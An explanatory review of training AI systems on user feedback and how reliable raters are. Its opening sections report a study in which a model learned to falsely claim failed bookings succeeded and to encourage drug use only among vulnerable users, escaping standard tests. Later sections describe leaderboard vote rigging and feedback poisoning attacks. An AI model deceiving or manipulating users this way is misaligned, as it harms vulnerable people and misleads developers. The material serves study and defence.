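Researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, other language models played the users, talked with the model and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model with KTO on the replies with especially high or low ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model. The conversations covered emotional support, booking tickets, deciding whether to do something harmful, and politics.

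When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to produce such replies within a few rounds. In the booking task, the model's ticket-buying software returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

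For the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in the first group while giving the second group appropriate advice. The result was similar when the notes distinguished the two groups by traits other than gullibility.

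A short calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose independent users give good advice an average reward of 0.9 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give good advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9. The model's average reward then depends on whom it encourages:

good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900

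If the model treats all users the same, good advice earns much higher ratings than misleading advice. But if it can tell which users are vulnerable, it can earn slightly higher ratings by misleading them, without lowering its ratings from the rest. The increase is so small that a developer who monitors the average rating would probably not notice it.

Hired annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what wins approval from annotators in general. A user who rates an answer also wrote the question, and may have revealed their worries or opinions earlier in the conversation.

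Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reliably detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the scores did not change. These tests use general questions, which lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

The study shows that this kind of targeting is possible, but not how likely it is in a real product. The researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that one of the four situations was unrealistic because people who followed harmful advice always had a good experience. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They found similar problems with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all were small models from 2024.

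### Can other signals keep approval in check?

Meta and OpenAI both defend using people's reactions as one signal among several. OpenAI says its thumbs data are "often useful" because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. User feedback may have contributed to the problem with the GPT-4o update, but it also helped to reveal the problem and was among the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With the reward model weighted at 0.1, their assistant earned more hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness.

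How well training on approval works depends on how the developer combines it with other signals. Suppose one reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for approval, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.1, the first reply wins by 0.60 to 0.51. If the weight on approval rises to 0.3, the second wins by 0.69 to 0.68. In any weighted sum, a less helpful reply can win if its approval score and the weight on approval are high enough.

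Meta's method did even less to prevent this. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a reply that scored well for hearts apparently did not have to score well for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also highly helpful. In the example, a minimum helpfulness of 0.7 would rule out the second reply at any weight. The same rule should discourage mid-conversation goodbyes, though the researchers have not tested it.

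A minimum score helps only if the second measure can detect the problem. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer people away from booking instead, a subtler manipulation that the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data was less effective. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still learned harmful behaviour, and its improved scores on standard tests made it look safer than it was.

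The second measure may also give higher scores to the answers users prefer. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, the model sometimes gave the higher score to the answer that was more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

Giving user approval less weight relative to other signals can limit the damage from training on it, as it did at Meta, but the developer has to know which failures to measure. OpenAI's primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, but its release process had no test to show that the update had weakened that check. At both companies, people noticed problems by using the assistant or reading its replies. Han and colleagues caution that such inspection does not scale and can miss finer changes in behaviour.

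## How can users manipulate what the system learns?

Users who reward flattery are usually sincere. Others give feedback that doesn't reflect their opinion of the answer, because they are in a hurry, joking, or trying to change what the system tells everyone else. These behaviours produce different patterns in the feedback, so a check that catches one can miss another.

| Behaviour | Motive | Typical trace |
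|---|---|---|
| Careless rating by paid workers | To finish quickly and get paid | Random or repeated ratings, or written reasons that all sound alike |
| Trolling | Amusement | Many wrong ratings from one account, on unrelated questions |
| Coordinated voting | To promote a product or a view | Many accounts favour the same thing, often with votes that look reasonable individually |
| Feedback poisoning | To make the system repeat a particular false claim | Repeated approval of one claim that few other people ask about |

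### Careless raters and machine-written reasons

Careless ratings are mostly noise, but enough of them can distort a result. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two unnamed models. When 10% of the votes were careless, two of the three models tested moved by five places in the ranking. According to the paper, a careless vote often looks the same as an honest vote on two answers of similar quality. The paper suggests asking voters to explain their choices in writing, which would discourage inattentive voters.

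A written reason is weaker evidence of attention now that a worker can have a chatbot write it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. The researchers used keystroke data and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. However, workers who were asked not to use one included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries.

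Both estimates date from 2023, so they are poor guides to what workers do today. Language models are also well suited to summarising, and Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether their figure applies to other work. Researchers are still concerned. The questionnaire for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) includes questions about what made researchers suspect that workers had used a language model, and whether the researchers used one to fill in the questionnaire itself.

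Machine-written justifications can be hard to spot because they are often good. *Prevalence and prevention* found that workers who used language models produced high-quality but very similar text. Suppose three workers ask the same chatbot why a passage answers a question, and it overlooks the same missing detail each time. Their agreement is closer to one opinion counted three times than to three independent opinions. A model trained on such justifications learns what a chatbot would say about the passage, which the developer could have collected from the chatbot directly without paying workers.

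### Trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to train a model when some of its users lie. They took sentences that crowdworkers had labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and divided 200 of them among about 20 simulated users. Half were helpers, who gave the correct labels. The other half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels in the main test, so about 40% of all labels were false.

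To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They then tried several filters:

- Removing single labels that disagreed with the model.
- Removing every label from a user who disagreed with the model too often.
- Doing both, so that the worst users lost all their labels and the others lost only the suspicious ones.
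- Scoring each label partly by the user's record.

The fourth filter gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × P(this label) + (1 − α) × average P(the user's other labels)

P is the model's probability for the label the user chose, and α sets how much P counts relative to the average for the user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users choose the same label, which the model gives a probability of 0.6. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If the second user's average 0.3, the score is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the first user's label and discards the second user's.

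The table shows the error rate of the final model on correctly labelled sentences. Safe and unsafe sentences count equally, so guessing would give 50%.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls label mostly at random | Trolls mark disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove single labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
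| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score labels partly by user's record | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing all of a user's labels worked less well than removing single labels, because it also discarded the fifth of trolls' labels that were correct. A user's record helped most when combined with a check on each label. Ju and colleagues explain that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so their other labels help to expose a lie that would look plausible on its own. But only 54% of the labels that the best filter removed in the main test were ones it was meant to catch, so it also discarded a lot of good data.

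Every filter in the table led to a higher error rate than using no filter when the trolls were those in the last column, who submitted only abuse without obvious swear words and always marked it as safe. A filter that looks for disagreement needs honest feedback on the same subject, and the researchers suggest that a lack of correctly labelled examples of this kind of abuse was part of the problem.

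The researchers also tested the first and fourth filters on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Taking the user's record into account helped here too. However, the users had not given ratings that could be true or false, so this test measured how well the filters found bad messages.

Trolls are unlikely to make up half of a real product's users, so the simulation probably exaggerates the damage. It also makes trolls easier to catch, because every simulated user supplied about ten labels. Most real users rate too rarely to have a record to judge them by.

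### Coordinated votes

Companies have more to gain from false votes than trolls do, because a high position on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) is good publicity for a model. The votes can also become training data, as they did for one of the models in Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on pairs of answers.

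The site hides the names of the two models until the user has voted, but this offers limited protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers could tell more than 95% of the time whether an answer came from a chosen model. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when that model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes. Because most pairs did not include the model, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those votes.

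*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on pairs that do not include it. The Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together, so if model B is just above model A, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and can let A overtake it. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, only hundreds of extra votes were needed to raise a model's rank. With 20,000 extra votes, models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the favoured model.

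Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a smaller public set of votes. They found that models were easiest to promote when several others had slightly higher scores. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) instead looked for the smallest change that would put a different model first.

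| Study | Votes in the data | Effect on the ranking | Votes changed or added | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | Different model in first place | 3 reversed, or 9 added | 0.01–0.02% |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | Rise of about 10 places on average | 20,000 added | About 1.2% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Rise of 2–3 places | Under 2,000 added | Under 2% |
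| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Rise of up to 20 places | Up to 10,000 added | Up to 10% |

The smallest figures reflect a very close race at the top more than a realistic attack. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the most influential votes with full knowledge of the data, and an attacker can't reverse other people's votes. When they required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader by deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They point out that rankings can be this fragile without anyone intending harm. Rankings based on MT-Bench were sturdier, which they think is probably because experts had judged answers to carefully written questions.

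Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. The researchers did not try to move the live ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

A campaign can succeed even with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated users who chose only prompts that suited their favourite model and then voted for the better answer. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place after extra comparisons in Hungarian. A company's employees could have a similar effect on a question-answering system by asking only about the company's best product and truthfully approving the answers.

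### Implanting a false claim

In feedback poisoning, an attacker tries to make the system give other people a particular false answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and vote on the replies, could do this. They trained open models with 7 billion parameters, mainly using KTO, which learns from single ratings.

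The first test was an upper bound that gave the attacker more power than any user has. False examples went directly into the training data and made up 10% of its 2,000 examples. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. This shows that training on ratings can change what a model states as fact, as well as its tone.

The results for an ordinary account were weaker. With the same number of examples and the same share of false ones, the model chose false claims about invented creatures in 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before training. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the change.

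Each question had only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A result of 51% means the model no longer preferred the truth, but not that it had adopted the false claim. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented creatures, the model gave its original answers in most tests. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them false, it gave the false claim in only 16% of open answers.

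The attack worked better when it reinforced something the model could already do. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model used an insecure programming pattern in 60% of its open answers to coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two behaviors it already has than to teach it a new fact.

They also tested whether honest feedback would dilute the attack, this time with false financial news. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% with none. The researchers conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share. They suspect that ordinary feedback does little to counter the attack because it concerns other subjects. A difference in subject was also a likely reason why Ju and colleagues' filters failed against disguised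 abuse.

With DPO, which trains on pairs, the model chose the false claims about the invented creatures in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 5% of open answers. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the attack was about as effective with DPO. The training method therefore seems to matter a great deal.

The researchers did not filter the feedback before training and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. They tried only a few false claims and no large models. Ten per cent is also a high share for one person. Two hundred examples from one account would be conspicuous in most products, since all the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study gave only about that many thumbs ratings in total. The dilution test is more worrying, because an attacker could spread 100 examples over many accounts.

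### Defences and their cost to honest minorities

Limits on each account make it harder for one person to cast many votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating*, moving a model from fifth place to first took 206,000 prompts. With a limit of 100 prompts a day, one account would need more than five years, but 100 accounts would need only three weeks. Limits therefore work best with a login and checks for automated accounts, which Chatbot Arena was adding when the paper came out. Similarly, if only five ratings from each account could enter the training data, a poisoner would need 20 accounts to supply 100 examples.

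A limit also reduces the influence of honest users who give a lot of feedback, such as the OpenAIReview user who voted down many comments. This matters most for small groups that depend on a few active people. If one volunteer provides half of a system's feedback in Welsh, a strict limit removes much of the evidence about its Welsh answers. Requiring a login may also put off people who ask about an illness or a legal problem and don't want to be identified.

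Giving less weight to users with a poor record is a better defence against trolls and careless raters. Simple checks can help too. Min and colleagues suspended simulated accounts that gave the same response 100 times in a row, which removed 80% of the benefit of the crudest form of vote rigging. More careful attackers can hide among ordinary users by casting some votes normally. When they did this with about 20% of their votes, a statistical test for unusual voters caught only 20% of the attackers, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

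Filters meant to remove dishonest ratings can also remove honest ones that disagree with the majority. In Ju and colleagues' test without trolls, most filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6% because they removed honest labels. People who consistently disagree with the majority could lose more of their ratings, including an expert who keeps rejecting a popular misconception. Methods that estimate each rater's accuracy can reduce this problem only if they compare ratings with something better than majority opinion.

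Filtering individual votes can remove a minority's views from the data. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model that the existing scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. Suppose 75% of users honestly prefer model A's answers to model B's. The filter would discard every new vote for B, and A would look like the unanimous choice. The filter also failed to stop the attack, since the better strategies still raised a model by at least six places.

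Coordinated votes and poisoning are easier to detect by comparing accounts than by examining one. Fleisig and colleagues recommend looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, because an honest voter's choices should sometimes hurt that model. They also suggest grouping prompts, such as by language, and giving each group equal weight, so that extra prompts in Hungarian, for example, would have much less effect on the overall ranking. But equal weights make each vote in a small group count for more, so a few dishonest voters in a rarely used language could gain influence.

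To detect poisoning, a developer could look for a sudden run of approval for one claim, especially on a subject few people ask about. Honest users can produce the same pattern when they share a problem or hear the same news. If many parents suddenly vote down an answer about a brand of infant formula, a competitor may have organised them, or the manufacturer may have recalled the product. Deleting these ratings could discard a real warning along with any false votes, so it is safer to keep them out of training until someone has checked for a recall.

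## How can the reliability of raters be measured?

Ratings can mislead a developer even when nobody tries to manipulate them. eBay shoppers could once rate the site's automatic translations of product titles from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation system with 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The system scored 28.4 before training on the ratings and 28.2 or 28.4 afterwards, depending on the method. Training on randomised ratings also gave 28.2.

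BLEU rose much more when the researchers trained the system to imitate only the translations with five stars, but the ratings weren't the reason. It reached 34.4 with those translations, 34.2 with a random selection of the same number, and 34.5 with all the translations. The system had never seen product titles before, so it was learning from the examples themselves. Without the random selection for comparison, the researchers might have credited the ratings.

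To find out what was wrong with the ratings, the researchers had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again. The annotators' average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers had given one title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators' ratings averaged 4.66. Three other people reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42.3%, mostly the high ones. They would probably have agreed with a larger share of the ratings as a whole, because half of all titles had five stars and the researchers had balanced the sample.

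Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, its photo or their last purchase. But the bilingual annotators had instructions and still agreed only slightly better than chance. The task itself may have been too hard, since many titles are strings of keywords that are difficult to judge as sentences.

### Five-point ratings and pairwise choices

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that unreliable ratings had caused the disappointing results at eBay. They collected more careful ratings and tested whether a system could learn from them. University students who knew German and English judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated one translation at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better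 of two. Both groups saw a quarter of the material twice.

The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, adjusted for personal scales | 0.28 | – |
| With the rater's own earlier judgment | 0.40 | 0.51 |
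| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

The students found it slightly easier to compare two things than to rate one, as people often assume, but they agreed with each other no better. They were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The adjustment in the second row corrects for strict and lenient raters. It subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and divides by how much their ratings vary. A 3 then counts as praise from someone who usually gives 2 and as criticism from someone who usually gives 4. Pairwise choices can't be adjusted this way. Neither can most ratings in a released product, because few users rate often enough.

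The students' ratings did improve the translations when researchers used them to train a reward model, which then trained the translation system. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with five-point ratings and to 27.8 with pairwise choices. Ratings calculated from the correct translations gave 28.2, so the students' ratings were nearly as useful. However, about 80% of the reward model's training examples came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. The main results don't include a reward model trained on the automatic scores alone, so they don't show how much the students contributed.

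Using only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled agreement but left BLEU at 28.1. One likely reason is that averaging had already removed most of the noise. If raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average depends on the number of raters, n, and the correlation between any two of them, r:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we treat alpha as this correlation, the average of 16 raters with an r of 0.28 has a reliability of 0.86. The average of eight raters with an r of 0.51 is only slightly more reliable, at 0.89. With two ratings per title, which is about the average at eBay, an r of 0.28 would give a reliability of only 0.44.

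The contrast with eBay therefore does not prove that individual shoppers were less reliable than the students. The students also had instructions, judged different material and rated each translation many more times.

### Test items with known answers

A developer can check raters by having them judge answers whose correct rating is already known. A qualification test does this before the raters start work. For FeedbackQA, Li and colleagues rated a set of question–answer pairs themselves and hired the crowdworkers whose ratings matched theirs most often. Such a test shows whether raters understand the labels, such as the difference between "could be improved" and "bad", but not whether they will stay attentive as they work.

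Developers check raters' attention during the work by mixing in unannounced items with known answers. When Li and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers, they included dummy pairs in which the passage came from a random place in the collection, and dropped workers who failed to recognise these as wrong. Someone who clicks at random among three labels will get one dummy right a third of the time, but five in a row only 0.4% of the time.

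Dummy pairs catch people who aren't reading, but they don't test judgment. Anyone who reads a question about gloves and a passage about visas will see that they don't match. The same person might not notice that a passage about care homes covers staff but not the students the question asks about. Known-answer items can include near misses like this one, but someone who knows the subject has to decide the right rating.

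A short test also measures accuracy only roughly. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 items right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so a pass mark of 80% will exclude some good raters and admit some poor ones. The known answers can also be used to correct raters' verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, with language models as judges, correcting the whole panel's verdicts usually worked better than dropping the least accurate judges. The same may be true of people, since a rater who calls 30% of good answers "bad" still provides information if the developer knows about this tendency.

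A developer can measure raters' reliability by checking how often users approve of wrong replies to questions that already have a verified answer. This avoids planting wrong answers in a released product, which would mislead people who need right ones.

### Repeated items

Developers can also show raters the same item twice and compare their judgments, which doesn't require knowing which judgment is right. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had originally found one answer only "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to test their models. Developers can't filter thumbs-up clicks this way because a click doesn't record how strongly the user feels.

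*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both repeated items and items with known answers. Its raters scored the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5. They gave identical texts the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. When they saw an ordinary pair again in reverse order, they gave the same overall similarity score in only 16 of 24 cases, though the average change was a third of a point. The raters were clearly paying attention, so the changes probably reflect the difficulty of the judgment.

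Consistency is not the same as accuracy. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will pass a test with repeated items perfectly.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two people label answers "good" or "bad", they will sometimes agree by luck, and more often if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

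Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers "good" and 10 "bad". They agree on 82 good answers and 2 bad ones, so their observed agreement is 84%. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, both would have said "good" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "bad" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each rater had used both labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

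In this example, the raters agree on 84% of the answers but rarely agree on which ones are bad. Each rejected ten, and only two of those were the same. This matters for user feedback because most ratings in some products are positive. In the most extreme case, both raters give every answer the same label, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened with one question in *PairPref* (2026), on which two annotators agreed in all 400 cases. *PairPref* points out that agreement on the most common category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

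Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, but on a five-star scale it treats 4 against 5 as just as much of a disagreement as 1 against 5. This may partly explain why the bilingual annotators at eBay scored only 0.12. Krippendorff's alpha can give less weight to smaller differences between ratings, and it can be used when some ratings are missing.

Low agreement is common even among specialists. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35). In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people choosing the better of two research proposals agreed with an alpha of 0.24, almost the same as for the students' pairwise choices. In *Evaluating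 Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), the five raters of a chatbot's reply all agreed in roughly a quarter of cases.

Raters who often disagree can still teach a model their majority view. The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model could predict the experts' preferences, which would be right if the experts were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. But if about 83% of experts preferred the same report in each pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), while a model that always picked the more popular report would agree with a given expert 83% of the time. In *What Proves You Wrong*, removing any one rater left the ranking of the models unchanged, despite the low alpha.

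### Estimating error rates without known answers

Known answers are hard to obtain, and a majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method that estimates each rater's accuracy and the true labels at the same time. The paper's example is medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true value.

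The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors. It repeats these two steps with the updated labels until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and calls an answer "bad", while two raters who are right 60% of the time call it "good". The method calculates how likely these three votes would be in each case:

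if the answer is good: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

if the answer is bad: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

If good and bad answers are equally common, the probability that this one is good is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2. The one reliable rater's judgment therefore outweighs the majority's.

In the next step, the reliable rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct judgment on this answer, and the other two get 0.2 each. If one of those two has a total credit of 55 over 100 answers, their estimated accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and their ratings have less influence in the next round. The full method estimates each rater's error rates separately for good and bad answers, so it can allow for a rater who is too lenient.

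A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much the Dawid–Skene method can improve on a majority vote. Two of the 12 simulated raters gave wrong labels on purpose. With three raters per item, the majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and the Dawid–Skene method 88.2%. With seven, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. When mediocre raters replaced those two raters, the Dawid–Skene method's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

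The method assumes that a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, drops this assumption:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly labeling an item with an easiness of 1, but only a 55% chance if the easiness is 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers the rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

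Both methods need several ratings of the same answer and many ratings from each person. Paid annotation provides these, but feedback from a product usually does not. If only one user has rated an answer, there is nothing to compare the rating with.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The Dawid–Skene method multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. In the example, suppose the two 60% raters always vote alike because both go by how confident the answer sounds. Their two votes then provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability that the answer is good is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14 instead of 0.2.

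With more raters, a shared bias can reverse the result. Suppose four people always vote for the confident answer and a fifth, an expert, is always right. The expert disagrees with the other four on 30 of 100 answers. The majority vote follows the four every time, so the method first estimates that they are 100% accurate and the expert 70%. The next round uses those figures and reaches the same labels, so the only reliable rater is rated the worst. Adding more raters like the four would increase the estimated confidence in these labels, and agreement statistics would not reveal the problem, because the four agree perfectly.

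This kind of error can occur even when each rater's true accuracy is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models as judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. Even with the correct accuracy for each judge, a method that assumes the judges are independent chooses the opposite label from one that accounts for this tendency.

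One way to measure the problem is to calculate how many independent raters a group is worth. If c is the average correlation between two raters' errors, the effective number is:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which made them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When raters are correlated, adding more soon stops helping. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

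These correlations were measured in language models, and people's errors may be more strongly or more weakly correlated. Calculating the correlation requires items with known answers, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether raters agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Developers can therefore use known-answer items to detect a shared bias that repeated items, kappa and the Dawid–Skene method all miss.

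### Who votes

Even accurate raters can give a misleading picture of a system if they aren't typical of its users. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. Suppose 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied and every vote is honest. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones vote, the developer receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 44% of the votes are positive.

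The group that votes can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs or decisions became more common among the rated conversations it studied during 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was true of all conversations or only the rated ones. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may vote to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the votes.

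Reweighting can correct part of the problem. Suppose an assistant answers 9,000 questions about recipes and 1,000 about bills. Users rate 1% of the recipe answers, and 90% of those ratings are positive. They rate 20% of the bill answers, and 40% of those ratings are positive. The raw average is 161 positive votes out of 290, or 56%. If the developer weights each subject by its share of questions instead of its share of votes, the estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

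This works only if the people who vote on a subject are typical of everyone who asked about it. If annoyed users are more likely to vote within each subject, the weights don't help, and the votes alone can't show how large the effect is. In the example with 1,000 users, 1.6% clicked thumbs up and 2% clicked thumbs down. Those figures fit a system that satisfies 80% of its users, if 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote. They fit equally well with a system that satisfies 40%, if the voting rates are 4% and 3.3%. More votes of the same kind would not show which is right, because there are three unknown quantities (the satisfaction rate and the two voting rates) and only two observed ones.

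The developer needs some outside information, such as how much more likely dissatisfied users are to vote:

satisfied users / dissatisfied users = (thumbs up / thumbs down) × (voting rate of dissatisfied users / voting rate of satisfied users)

In the example, the voting rates differ by a factor of 5, so the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is (16 / 20) × 5 = 4, which means 80% are satisfied. With a factor of 2.5, the estimate would be 67%.

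Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this approach with simulated votes on about 10,000 answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had rated as good. Simulated dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the votes | 26.2% |
| Votes reweighted by subject | 37.9% |
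| Reweighted, with assumptions about who votes | 54.8% (range 37.6–72.0%) |
| Actual share | 62.5% |

Reweighting by subject removed about a third of the error, and the assumptions about voting removed most of the rest. But the test was favourable to those assumptions, because the researchers assumed that about 7% of satisfied users vote, which was also the average in their simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote, the estimate based on the same assumptions was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

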